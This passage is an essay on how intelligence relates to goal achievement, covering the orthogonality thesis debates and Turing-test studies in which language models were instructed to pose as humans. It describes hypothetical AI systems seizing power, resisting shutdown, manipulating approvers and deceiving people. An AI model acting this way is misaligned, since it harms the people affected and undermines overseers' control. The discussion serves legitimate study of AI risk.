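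The calculation requires knowing the agent's preferences. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a billion, so it would count as 30 bits if somebody had wanted that sequence. A fire that destroys a factory is also very unlikely, but it is evidence of optimization only if the machine in charge preferred it. The fire can't be the only evidence for that preference. Yudkowsky proposes inferring the preferences from some of the evidence and checking whether they help predict the rest. An investigator who suspects that a machine burned down the factory for the insurance money should look for other signs, such as disabled sprinklers.

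One reader pointed out that an unlikely success can be evidence that no powerful optimizer was at work. If any optimizer that might have been present would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result suggests there wasn't one, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

The number of bits also depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of several proposals, assumes a default, such as what to expect if the agent does nothing. Suppose an engineer has wired up two buttons, one that opens a dam and one that turns on the lights, and a machine with the goal of causing a flood presses the first. The flood scores many bits if the default is ordinary weather, because floods are rare, but only one bit if the default is pressing one of the two buttons at random. The engineer did most of what was needed to cause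 the flood, so we can learn little about the machine from the size of the disaster.

### The gift of ten billion dollars

In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the economist Robin Hanson asked how this account distinguished intelligence from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. Muehlhauser (2011) writes in *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* that if Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars, he could achieve far more goals in far more environments, but nobody would say he had become more intelligent.

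Muehlhauser adopts Yudkowsky's solution of dividing optimization power by the resources used. In an earlier essay, *Optimization*, Yudkowsky used this idea to explain why he calls evolution stupid by human standards, even though it has produced butterflies, which engineers can't make. Evolution needed millions of species and an immense amount of time, while engineers get their results with far less. One reader noted that without some allowance for resources, the best method would usually be to try every possibility.

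Legg and Hutter regard efficiency as an important goal for AI research but not as part of what intelligence means. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Others disagree. Smith's *Mathematical definition of "intelligence"* (2006) lets scores build up over time, so slow solvers fall behind, and François Chollet's later formula lowers a system's score for the built-in knowledge and experience it relies on.

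The gift is less of a problem for Legg and Hutter's formula than for their one-sentence definition. The formula treats money as part of the environment. Muehlhauser with ten billion dollars is the same agent in a richer environment, and his score stays the same because it already covers both rich and poor environments. A faster processor, however, can raise a machine's score because it can change which actions the machine chooses.

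Dividing by resources has its own difficulties, starting with how to put time, money, energy and computing power on a single scale. It also matters whether the calculation uses the resources an agent spent or those it had available. If it uses those available, a person who solves a problem for five dollars would score lower after inheriting a million, despite being no less intelligent. A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Economic definition of intelligence*, adds that what counts as a resource depends on an agent's final goal, since a resource is something the agent could have spent on another goal. Spending gold would be a real loss to a machine whose only final goal was to own gold, while a machine that wanted paperclips would value gold only as a way to pay for steel.

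A machine's score before dividing by the resources it used is often more useful for predicting harm, because a wasteful machine with a huge budget could overwhelm a brilliant one with none. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that real-world power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Its example is Donald Trump, whose power comes from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, not from having the most effective brain on Earth. Likewise, if a machine did great damage because people had put it in charge of a power grid, its position might explain the damage more than its intelligence.

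### Whose goals count

Like Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition, neither measure depends on whose interests a goal serves. A machine could be rewarded for each patient who recovers in one hospital, and for each patient who dies in an otherwise identical one. The second hospital takes hardly any longer to describe than the first, so learning to kill patients would add about as much to the machine's universal intelligence as learning to cure them. Some philosophers would say that an intelligent agent should also judge the goal itself, which the formula does not measure.

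Leike and Hutter point out that getting the lowest possible score is as hard as getting the highest. An agent that is excellent at earning rewards could become equally good at avoiding them by treating every 1 as a 0 and every 0 as a 1. An extremely low score is therefore a sign of ability, while an agent that acts aimlessly will score between the extremes.

Armstrong's machine is more likely to be indifferent to what its owner wants. A machine with a fixed final goal of its own might ignore the rewards in Legg and Hutter's formula and score poorly, like the girl who hands in a blank booklet of puzzles, however good it was at seizing iron. Yudkowsky's measure starts from the machine's own preferences, so the iron would count in its favour once observers had worked out those preferences. Yudkowsky accepts that some powerful optimizers would steer towards outcomes that are not good. He argues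 that anyone discussing whether AI could harm humanity needs only the idea of a powerful optimization process, because a machine that was "not really intelligent" could still kill people.

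## Whether a harmful goal counts against intelligence

Yudkowsky thinks it hardly matters whether people call a dangerous machine intelligent, but other writers disagree. They think that pursuing a destructive goal would show that a machine lacked intelligence, and that without it, the machine could hardly defeat anyone. If they are right, the intelligence that would make a machine hard to stop would also keep it from doing harm.

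Those who count a harmful goal against a machine's intelligence are arguing against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Bostrom claims that "more or less" any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He does not predict that intelligent machines will have terrible goals. The words "more or less" leave room for a few exceptions, such as the goal of becoming less intelligent, which an agent could not pursue well for long. The thesis is also about goals and not beliefs, so a machine could know everything about what people value and still have making paperclips as its only goal.

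### What the foreman's plan is evidence of

Armstrong's story of the paperclip factory supports the thesis by undermining the everyday inference that someone who carries out an instruction harmfully has probably misunderstood it. The owner hears that the foreman plans to invade the neighbouring countries. Most likely, the foreman either misunderstood the instruction or understood it and wants something else. The second explanation is very hard to believe of a human foreman, because people who run factories want things like wages, a quiet life and praise, and hardly anyone would start a war for paperclips.

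So the inference relies on what the owner already knows about human goals. Suppose he thinks that one foreman in ten thousand would misread an instruction this badly, and that one in a million values paperclips above everything else. When he hears about the plan, he should think a misreading is a hundred times more likely than a strange goal. But he has no reason to use the one-in-a-million figure for a machine. If he thought that machines had strange goals as often as they badly misread instructions, he should think the two explanations equally likely.

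The plan is no longer good evidence that the machine is incompetent, but it isn't evidence of competence either. To judge the machine's competence, the owner would have to check details such as whether the troop numbers add up and whether the plan allows for what the other army will do. Armstrong stipulates that the machine is superintelligent, but his critics think the plan itself should make us doubt that.

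### The "artificially stupid" machine

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued in a 2018 interview, Quillette's *Steven Pinker*, that a system single-mindedly making paperclips, oblivious to other goals such as not turning people into paperclips, would be "artificially stupid". He added that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a thing and give it power.

*We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from Steven Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now*, compares the machines people fear to robots in a television comedy. When someone says "Grab the waiter", the robot hoists the head waiter into the air, and when someone says "Kill the light", it pulls out a pistol. Pinker thinks the catastrophes that worry people involve the same kind of mistake, because they require a machine brilliant enough to rewire human brains but so dim that it causes havoc by misunderstanding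 a simple request. He argues in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that engineers could not forget to install the ability to balance conflicting goals, because that ability "is intelligence". He says the same about the ability to work out what a speaker intends.

But the same essay defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and calls the goals themselves "extraneous to the intelligence". Pinker needs this definition to answer a different fear, that clever machines will want to dominate people. He replies that humans want to dominate because they evolved by competing with one another, and a machine designed by people need not share that desire. It could be like the shmoos, creatures in an old comic strip who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. The shmoos illustrate the orthogonality thesis well, because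 if an ingenious creature can want to be eaten, it is hard to see why one couldn't want paperclips.

Pinker's two positions are compatible only if having a single goal is a failure of skill. Someone crossing a road wants to stay alive as well as reach the other side, so it would be stupid to forget about staying alive. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips ignores human lives because its goal doesn't include them, not because it has forgotten them. Similarly, a machine that floods a town while regulating the water behind a dam has misunderstood its operators only if it was trying to do what they wanted. In that case the flood would be evidence of incompetence, but if the machine's only goal was to control the water level, the flood might be the result of excellent planning.

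Pinker's remaining claim is that nobody would be foolish enough to build such a machine and put it in charge. This may be true, but it concerns the builders' competence.

### Many goals, one ranking

Pinker debated these points with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the leading AI textbook, in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat* (2020). Pinker accepted the orthogonality thesis, which he called a fancy name for a distinction the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume drew. Hume held that we can use reason to work out how to get what we want, but we can't decide what to want by reason alone.

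Russell objected that Pinker was nonetheless using "intelligent" to mean that a machine "always behaves in whatever way we think we wish". Under that definition there would be no problem, but nobody would be closer to knowing how to build an intelligent machine. Russell preferred the term "superoptimizer", meaning a machine that is extremely good at achieving whatever objective people give it. Pinker agreed that a superoptimizer with a single goal would be a menace but still called it "self-evidently unintelligent", so their disagreement at this point was about terminology.

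Pinker and Russell also disagreed about whether giving a machine more goals would help. Pinker pointed out that engineers who design a car to get from A to B quickly also fit brakes, a steering wheel and a catalytic converter. Russell answered that any number of goals still adds up to a single ranking of possible futures. Suppose a delivery robot gains one point for each parcel it delivers and loses 50 for each pedestrian it injures. It ranks a day with 60 parcels and no injuries (60 points) above a day with 100 parcels and one injury (50 points), so it balances the two goals sensibly. But it would also drive through every garden in town to deliver a sixty-first parcel, because the score doesn't include gardens.

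Russell expects any list of what people value to leave something out. He doubts that anyone writing one would think to include the colour of the sky, yet people would be very upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. A powerful optimizer will often push whatever is missing to an extreme, because doing so gains it a little more of what is listed. A machine could therefore balance a thousand goals superbly, which Pinker regards as the essence of intelligence, and still do terrible harm because of one omission.

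Pinker replied that engineers would discover such problems by testing. Russell doubted that their tests could be thorough enough for a machine more powerful than people. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of sums and still missed an error in its arithmetic, even though a chip is much simpler than the world. Russell also described an exchange with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, who told him that only someone extremely stupid would put the wrong objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. When Russell asked about maximizing clicks, LeCun said that Facebook had given that up years ago because it was the wrong objective.

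Russell's anecdote shows that able engineers can give a system the wrong objective. But Facebook noticed the mistake and corrected it, which is what Pinker would expect. Russell did not think it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because he expected early warnings. He complained that engineers could not prevent a failure they refused to discuss.

Pinker had a better argument against the disaster stories. He pointed out that the complexity that keeps people from predicting everything a machine might do also limits what the machine can predict. It would have to learn about the physical world by experiment, which takes time, and people would react to it in chaotic ways. These obstacles would hamper a machine equally whether its goal was to cure cancer or to make paperclips.

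### The nanny that knows better

When a machine does something its makers did not want, it may be incompetent if it misunderstood them, but its behavior is harder to explain if it understood them perfectly. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that a machine that understood them and did it anyway would be incoherent. In his example, programmers tell a machine to maximize human happiness, and it decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure, whether they like it or not.

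Loosemore imagines the programmers pointing out that the machine's reasoning is capable of error, and that a design fault which makes it act against their intentions is a perfect example. He thinks that the story makes sense only if the machine replies, "I don't care." His argument against this reply has four steps:

1. A superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning was fallible. Its abstract concepts would be vague, its probabilities would contain errors, and it would often have to stop searching before it had considered every possibility.
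2. The programmers' protest is strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong in this case.
3. The machine nevertheless treats its conclusion as beyond question. Loosemore calls this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
4. No coherent intelligence could know that it was fallible and act as though it were infallible.

He even predicts that a machine with this design would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

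The second step is the weak point. Armstrong distinguishes between knowing what people meant and caring about it, and the protest is evidence only of what the programmers meant. A machine whose goal is to raise dopamine levels can agree that they wanted something else, that they made a mistake in the code, and that everyone will hate the drip. It has no false belief to correct, and nothing it has agreed to gives it a reason to stop.

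Players of losing chess are in a similar position. The pieces move as in ordinary chess, but the first player to get rid of them all wins. A spectator who thinks he is watching ordinary chess may shout that White is about to lose her queen. She already knows that, and she knows it would be a blunder in ordinary chess.

A machine can doubt all of its beliefs while keeping the same goal. If it refused to check whether the drip actually raised dopamine levels, it would be incompetent, and Loosemore's criticism would be fair. But the machine did not arrive at its final goal by reasoning, so the possibility of errors in its reasoning is no reason to doubt that goal.

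Loosemore describes an earlier debate that involved the same confusion. Yudkowsky had imagined a superintelligence that judges its success using a network that learned to recognize happiness from pictures of smiling people. It fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that a machine able to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human one. It surely could, but the part of the machine that scores outcomes must also treat the two differently.

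Loosemore's remedy is code that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had also thought this a good idea, but warned that a machine with the goal of making its programmers satisfied with its code might rewire their brains to satisfy them. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to check with people before it acts would operate on them first. This is a good question if the machine is programmed to ask permission and abide by the answer. But if it is programmed to obtain as much approval as possible, rewiring people's brains is an effective way to do that. A programmer who meant to write the first instruction could easily write the second without realizing it.

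A machine can also have the goal of doing what people mean. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes an old computer with a command called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". A programmer who got an error message could type it, and the computer would try to guess what she had wanted, which worked surprisingly often. If a far more capable machine had the final goal of doing what people meant, forcing a dopamine drip on them would be a blunder, and Loosemore would be right to call it stupid.

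### Does Loosemore only redefine the word?

Loosemore accuses Legg and Hutter of changing the meaning of "intelligence" so that they can apply it to machines like the nanny. He thinks a definition should start from what the world's people, then seven billion, were already doing. His opponents can make the same complaint about him. If a machine that ignores its makers' intentions doesn't count as intelligent, then by definition no intelligent machine will ignore them, but we learn nothing from this about what a machine could do.

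However, Loosemore also makes a claim about engineering, based on a contrast between two designs. In one, the machine reasons in explicit logical statements and has its goals written in the same form. In the other, which he considers more like the human brain, a huge number of simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. He expects the values of a machine with the second design to depend on many things at once, so that no single badly written goal could control it. When he wrote, nobody had come close to building a machine with human-level abilities using the first design, whereas every human was an example of the second.

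This could be true however intelligence is defined. Perhaps a machine flexible enough to outwit people would also have to be flexible about its goals. But humans are weak evidence that the second design is safe. Some of those seven billion people were murderers, and many of the murderers knew what their victims wanted. Neural networks also resemble Loosemore's second design more than his first, and researchers have trained some that skilfully pursue a goal their designers did not intend.

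### Two kinds of intelligence in one argument

The philosophers Müller and Cannon do not claim that a machine with a bad goal would have to be stupid. They object to the way the word "intelligence" works in the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction, which they reconstruct as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
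2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They think both premises are true when read charitably, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first requires general intelligence, because a machine would need a wide range of abilities to escape human control. The second requires instrumental intelligence, because a machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and perhaps reject them. An argument that uses one word in two senses is invalid, as in "Banks lend money, and a river has two banks, so a river lends money."

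Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of intelligence throughout, starting with instrumental intelligence. Chess programs have plenty of it, but nobody fears that they will wipe out humanity, because they know nothing about the world beyond the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that does become dangerous. It realizes that it would win more often with more computing power and a secure electricity supply, and may conclude that the safest course is to kill everyone. Müller and Cannon argue that to get that far, it must stop treating chess as the whole problem and consider the wider context. An adult playing chess with a child can do this too, and may decide that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. If the computer can think about its electricity supply, they see no reason why it could not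 also ask whether winning matters.

Müller and Cannon also compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem remains much the same throughout the battle. The general has to keep deciding what the problem is, and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. They think calling both "problem solvers" hides an important difference. But the example doesn't show anyone revising a final goal, because the general who gives up the battle still wants to win the war. A better example for their purpose would be a general who began to wonder whether her side deserved to win.

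Their most detailed example is a hypothetical Go program that is vastly better than any real one. They list thoughts that the standard argument allows the program to have and others that the argument seems to rule out. The table paraphrases some of them.

| Thoughts the program can have | Thoughts it supposedly can't have |
|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose. | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery. |
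| I can't win if someone turns me off. | I am responsible for my actions. |
| The more I dominate the world, the better my chances. | Dominating the world may cause suffering and violate rights. |
| Killing all humans would make me more likely to win. | Some things matter more than whether I win at Go. |

They find the division arbitrary because a program that could work out everything on the left should also be able to think of the things on the right.

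If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, the orthogonality thesis is hard to defend. A defender could argue that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, that they could but wouldn't, that reflection would never change their goals, or that they would not act on the change. Müller and Cannon answer that people sometimes do reflect on their goals, change them, and act on the change. Even someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could think it over and stop.

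### Judging a goal by the goal one already has

The mathematician Olle Häggström agrees, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, although he thinks its design might affect how often it did so. He also agrees that it would act on any new goal it adopted, since a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. But he doubts that reflection would often lead it to adopt a new goal.

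He asks what happens when a paperclip machine considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it still compares the two by the number of paperclips each would produce. If it expects to make a billion paperclips by keeping its present goal and only a thousand by switching, it won't switch. Russell had raised the same puzzle with Pinker. An agent that changes its objectives can expect to fail at its current ones, so it is unclear why it would ever change them.

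There are exceptions. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI, one that wants to preserve ecosystems, captures the paperclip machine and asks it to adopt that goal instead. If the machine agrees, its captor will create and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip in sight. The machine calculates that it will get more paperclips by agreeing, so it rewrites its own goal. It has reflected on a final goal and changed it, yet every step of its reasoning was about how to get paperclips. Häggström concludes that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, and that the standard argument doesn't need a second meaning of intelligence.

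The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its fixation on paperclips and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal could never have been simply to make paperclips, but must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then switch". This reply makes the theory too easy to defend, because whatever a machine ends up doing, someone can say that was its real goal all along. Häggström admits to "a bit of circularity", since he assumes that an intelligent machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he set out to defend.

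The human evidence doesn't clearly support either side. A lawyer who retrains as a nurse may have adopted a new final goal, or she may have realized that law would never give her what she had always wanted. Teenagers acquire new final goals when they start to fall in love, but they don't reason their way into them. Häggström suggests that people change their goals so readily because they are confused about what they want, and that a single-minded machine would have a clearer view of itself. His closest human comparison to such a machine is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. Few people would see the addict's single-mindedness as a sign of insight, although he might plan the robbery cleverly.

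Groups of people may also be worse than individuals at reconsidering their goals. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Russell borrowed an argument from the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who compares the fossil fuel industry to a superintelligent machine with a badly chosen objective. The people in the industry can all reflect on right and wrong, but the industry kept pursuing profit and, in Russell's view, outwitted everyone who objected. Pinker's simpler explanation was that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage.

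### Considering a moral claim and accepting it

Häggström answers the list of Go thoughts by distinguishing between being able to consider a claim and coming to accept it. A superintelligent program could certainly consider whether killing all humans would be bad, because people can, but it wouldn't necessarily conclude that it was. Häggström compares this with the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, which a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept because intelligence includes the ability to avoid false beliefs.

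Müller and Cannon's original list includes the thought that killing all humans has "negative utility", other things being equal. Whether a program should accept this moral claim depends on what "negative utility" means. For a program that values only victories at Go, it means fewer victories. If the killings didn't change the number of games the program won, their utility would be zero, and the program would be right to reject the claim.

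Müller and Cannon could reply that they were not talking about the program's own scale of value. So Häggström tries a definition that doesn't mention the program's goals, taking the claim to mean that killing everyone would reduce the total of pleasure minus suffering in the world. The program could easily work out that this was true, but it would carry on because its goal concerns Go, not pleasure or suffering.

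This is a good answer to the objection that the two columns are arbitrary. The program can have every thought in both columns, but only some of those thoughts affect what it does. But the answer would fail if recognizing a moral truth were enough to change what an agent wanted.

### Moral facts and the motive to act on them

Many philosophers are moral realists, which means they believe in moral facts that don't depend on anyone's goals. If there are no such facts, a machine can't discover by reflection that its goal is wrong. Müller and Cannon say that people who rely on the assumption that there are none should state and defend it. They add that such people could call human extinction bad only according to their own ethics, and could not even discuss it with someone who disagreed. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he is very sceptical of moral realism but argues about ethics almost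 every day.

Moral realism by itself would not make intelligent machines good. Häggström identifies three conditions, which he jointly calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order":

- There are objective moral facts.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them must act on them.

If all three hold, he accepts that most of his argument fails, and the paperclip machine can be expected to stop making paperclips unless making them is morally right. But if even one is false, a machine could be extremely intelligent and keep a terrible goal. For example, it might be unable to find out what is right, or it might know but not be motivated to do it.

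The third condition is an especially strong form of moral internalism, the view that moral judgement and motivation necessarily go together. Immanuel Kant thought that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it, while Hume denied this. Bostrom has said that Hume's view would support the orthogonality thesis but that the thesis doesn't depend on it. A weaker form of internalism says only that someone who judges an action to be wrong has some motive not to do it. That would be little protection, because a stronger motive could outweigh that one, just as most people who lie do so knowing that lying is wrong.

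Müller and Cannon ask whether a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation, and whether a machine that lacked motivation would be dangerous. But a machine without moral motives can still have other motives, such as the Go program's goal of winning.

More recent work has mostly defended the independence of intelligence and goals. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung rejects two arguments that a superintelligence must have good goals. The first appeals to moral realism and internalism, and Dung thinks it rests on a misunderstanding of what internalism implies. The second is that intelligence and the ability to reason about morality depend on each other. Dung replies that this is based on a misreading of the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. Dung also argues that the current state of AI research gives further reasons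 to think a superintelligence could have bad goals.

In a summary of the paper for a general audience, Dung grants that a smarter person should, other things being equal, be better at moral reasoning and know more about morality. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. This suggests that intelligence and decency may tend to go together in people, but people also share a long childhood and social instincts, so it isn't evidence that the two must go together in every agent. Moral understanding can even make an agent more dangerous. A good confidence trickster, for example, needs to know what his victims consider honest behaviour, and may know it better than they do.

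Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, worry that people tacitly assume a more capable AI system will also be safer. They argue that if the orthogonality thesis is right, extra intelligence alone can't reduce the danger. A company that had only improved its system's planning would then have no reason to expect it to behave better.

In his conversation with Russell, Pinker argued that intelligence could lead to morality even without moral facts. Anyone whose interests depend on how others treat them will need to persuade those people, and saying "only my interests count" persuades nobody, because everyone else could say the same. So the need to give reasons pushes an agent towards treating other people's interests like its own. This may well be true of people, who can't get far alone. But it would apply less and less as a machine grew more powerful, since a machine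 that could get what it wanted by force or deception wouldn't need to persuade anyone honestly.

Another position lies between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. Armstrong suggested to Häggström that they picture a machine's changing goal as a path and ask where such paths end. The orthogonality thesis implies that almost any goal could be an end point, while the Tall Order implies that there is only one. Perhaps only a moderate number of goals would survive reflection. A machine's goal could then sometimes be evidence that it had not reflected very much, but an observer would first need to know which goals survive, and people's horror at a goal would not be enough to show that.

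Even a machine with perfect moral knowledge and motivation might kill everyone. Bostrom considers the possibility that morality simply requires maximizing pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on this would turn as much matter as it could into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains would be an inefficient use of the material. Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome, though they don't endorse that conclusion. If it were the best outcome, even someone who considered reflection on goals essential to intelligence could not call the machine stupid for causing it.

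Nobody knows whether the Tall Order is true, so Häggström recommends giving it a probability between zero and one. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 10% if the Tall Order is false and at zero if it is true, and thinks it has a 30% chance of being true. Their overall estimate should then be 7%. Müller and Cannon would not object to taking the remaining risk seriously. They acknowledge that they may have made a mistake or overlooked a better argument, and that the stakes are high enough to make existential risk from AI worth investigating.

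## Tests of imitation and the demand for understanding

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, wanted a question that an experiment could answer. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with "Can machines think?" but within a page replaces that question with a party game. He wrote that if the question's meaning depended on how people ordinarily use the words, the way to answer it would be an opinion poll, which he thought absurd.

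### The imitation game

In Turing's imitation game, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. If asked about his hair, he might claim that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can say the same. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will guess wrong as often as before. In the version that most researchers now call the Turing test, the interrogator questions a person and a machine and has to say which is the person.

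Turing liked the typed questions because they separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. The machine doesn't have to look human, and the interrogator can still ask it about sonnets or chess. He also considered the objection that a machine might think in its own way and so lose the game, just as a man pretending to be a machine would be given away by his slow arithmetic. He called this objection very strong, but said that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. Passing the test would be evidence that a machine can think, though a machine that failed might be able to think too.

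The imitation game is also a contest, which the machine wins by misleading an interrogator who is trying to catch it. This makes its mistakes hard to interpret. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, gets the answer 105621, which is 100 too low. That error would be evidence of incompetence in an arithmetic exam, but it could be a good move in the game, because people make slips like that and an instant correct answer would look suspicious.

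People often quote five minutes and 70% as the pass mark for the Turing test. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that these figures come from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000. His criterion was the comparison with the original game.

### Machines that pass

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026, results first released in 2025), Jones and Bergen ran the game with 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from an online recruitment service. Each interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The analysis covered 1,023 games.

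Jones and Bergen instructed all the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them useful background such as recent news. They also told some models to adopt the persona of a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. They later repeated the experiment with 15-minute games. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

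| Machine | Persona instruction | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | yes | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | none | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% | not tested |

A machine would score about 50% if interrogators couldn't tell it from a person, but also if they weren't trying. The interrogators usually identified ELIZA as a machine, so they can't all have been guessing.

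Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in 73% of games. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators can only compare each witness with their own ideas of how people and machines behave. Some picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would never be so rude. Unlike GPT-4.5, the human witnesses were not told to play an introverted teenager, and they might have done better with that instruction.

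In Jones and Bergen's test, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the more reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that it lacked knowledge an AI would be expected to have. A machine could therefore lose by showing too much knowledge, and it would lose every time if it truthfully said it was a machine. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence.

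The persona instruction doubled GPT-4.5's score. Without it, the score was not statistically significantly different from ELIZA's. The model was the same in both conditions, so it must already have been able to write like a shy teenager, but it didn't work out on its own that this was the way to win. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human-like but may be less able "to figure out what it would take".

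That is a weakness by the goal-achievement criterion, because the model had the goal but failed to find the means. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. But then the developers would have done the planning.

A newer model has since done this part of the planning itself. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran the test in Finnish and expected the model to fail because its training data would contain much less Finnish than English. They described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to suggest a prompt. It proposed posing as a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, leaves some sentences unfinished and forgets details. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers.

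In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Segersven and Henttonen counted this as a pass because the judges did not do significantly better than chance, but with so few games, that would have required about 23 correct judgments. The judges' reasons are more informative. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One witness recommended buying Bitcoin at 18, and the other advised, in colloquial Finnish, worrying less about what other people think. The judge took the second witness for the human because of the slang and a missing comma, but it was the model. Judges cited colloquial language in 23 assessments, of which two were right and 15 were wrong.

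The machines do much worse when they have to speak aloud. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best English-speaking system to be human 38% of the time and real speakers 87% of the time. A system with a slightly metallic voice might be as good at conversation as one that passes in text, which is why Turing kept voices out of his game.

Passing the test shows that a machine can achieve one particular goal against people who are trying to stop it, though they can only type questions and the game soon ends. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". If a model posed as a pensioner's grandson and took her savings, the harm would be evidence of the same competence that the test measures. (It would also have to persuade her to pay, which is a separate skill.)

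### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that no amount of good conversation could prove that a machine was intelligent. He first pointed out that judges might reject an intelligent machine because of its mechanical style, or gullibly accept a mindless one. The program ELIZA, for example, mostly looks for keywords. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", it may respond with a question about what else comes to mind when they think of their father. Yet the secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

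Block therefore dropped the judge and gave his opponents a better definition, under which a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. He wrote "capacity" because an intelligent machine might not use its abilities, for example if it believed acting intelligently was against its interests. He then described a machine that fits the definition but, in his view, has no more intelligence than a toaster.

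The machine's programmers choose a length of conversation, say an hour, and list every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side makes sense. When the interrogator types a first remark, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types the fourth. It continues like this until the hour is up, relying entirely on the thinking the programmers did when they wrote the list.

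Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He didn't require that processing to be human, and thought it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent because their psychological mechanisms were quite different from ours. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, rejects his conclusion and locates the machine's failing in its linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes.

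But a machine like this could achieve goals just as well, at least in conversation. If its programmers kept only the replies most likely to talk a bank clerk into transferring money, the bank would lose as much as it would to a human fraudster who typed the same words. Legg and Hutter's formula treats the two alike, because Block's machine earns the same rewards as a person who would give the same replies, until its list runs out. If Block is right, two agents can be equally good at achieving goals although only one of them is intelligent, so the goal-achievement criterion can't be a complete account of what "intelligent" means.

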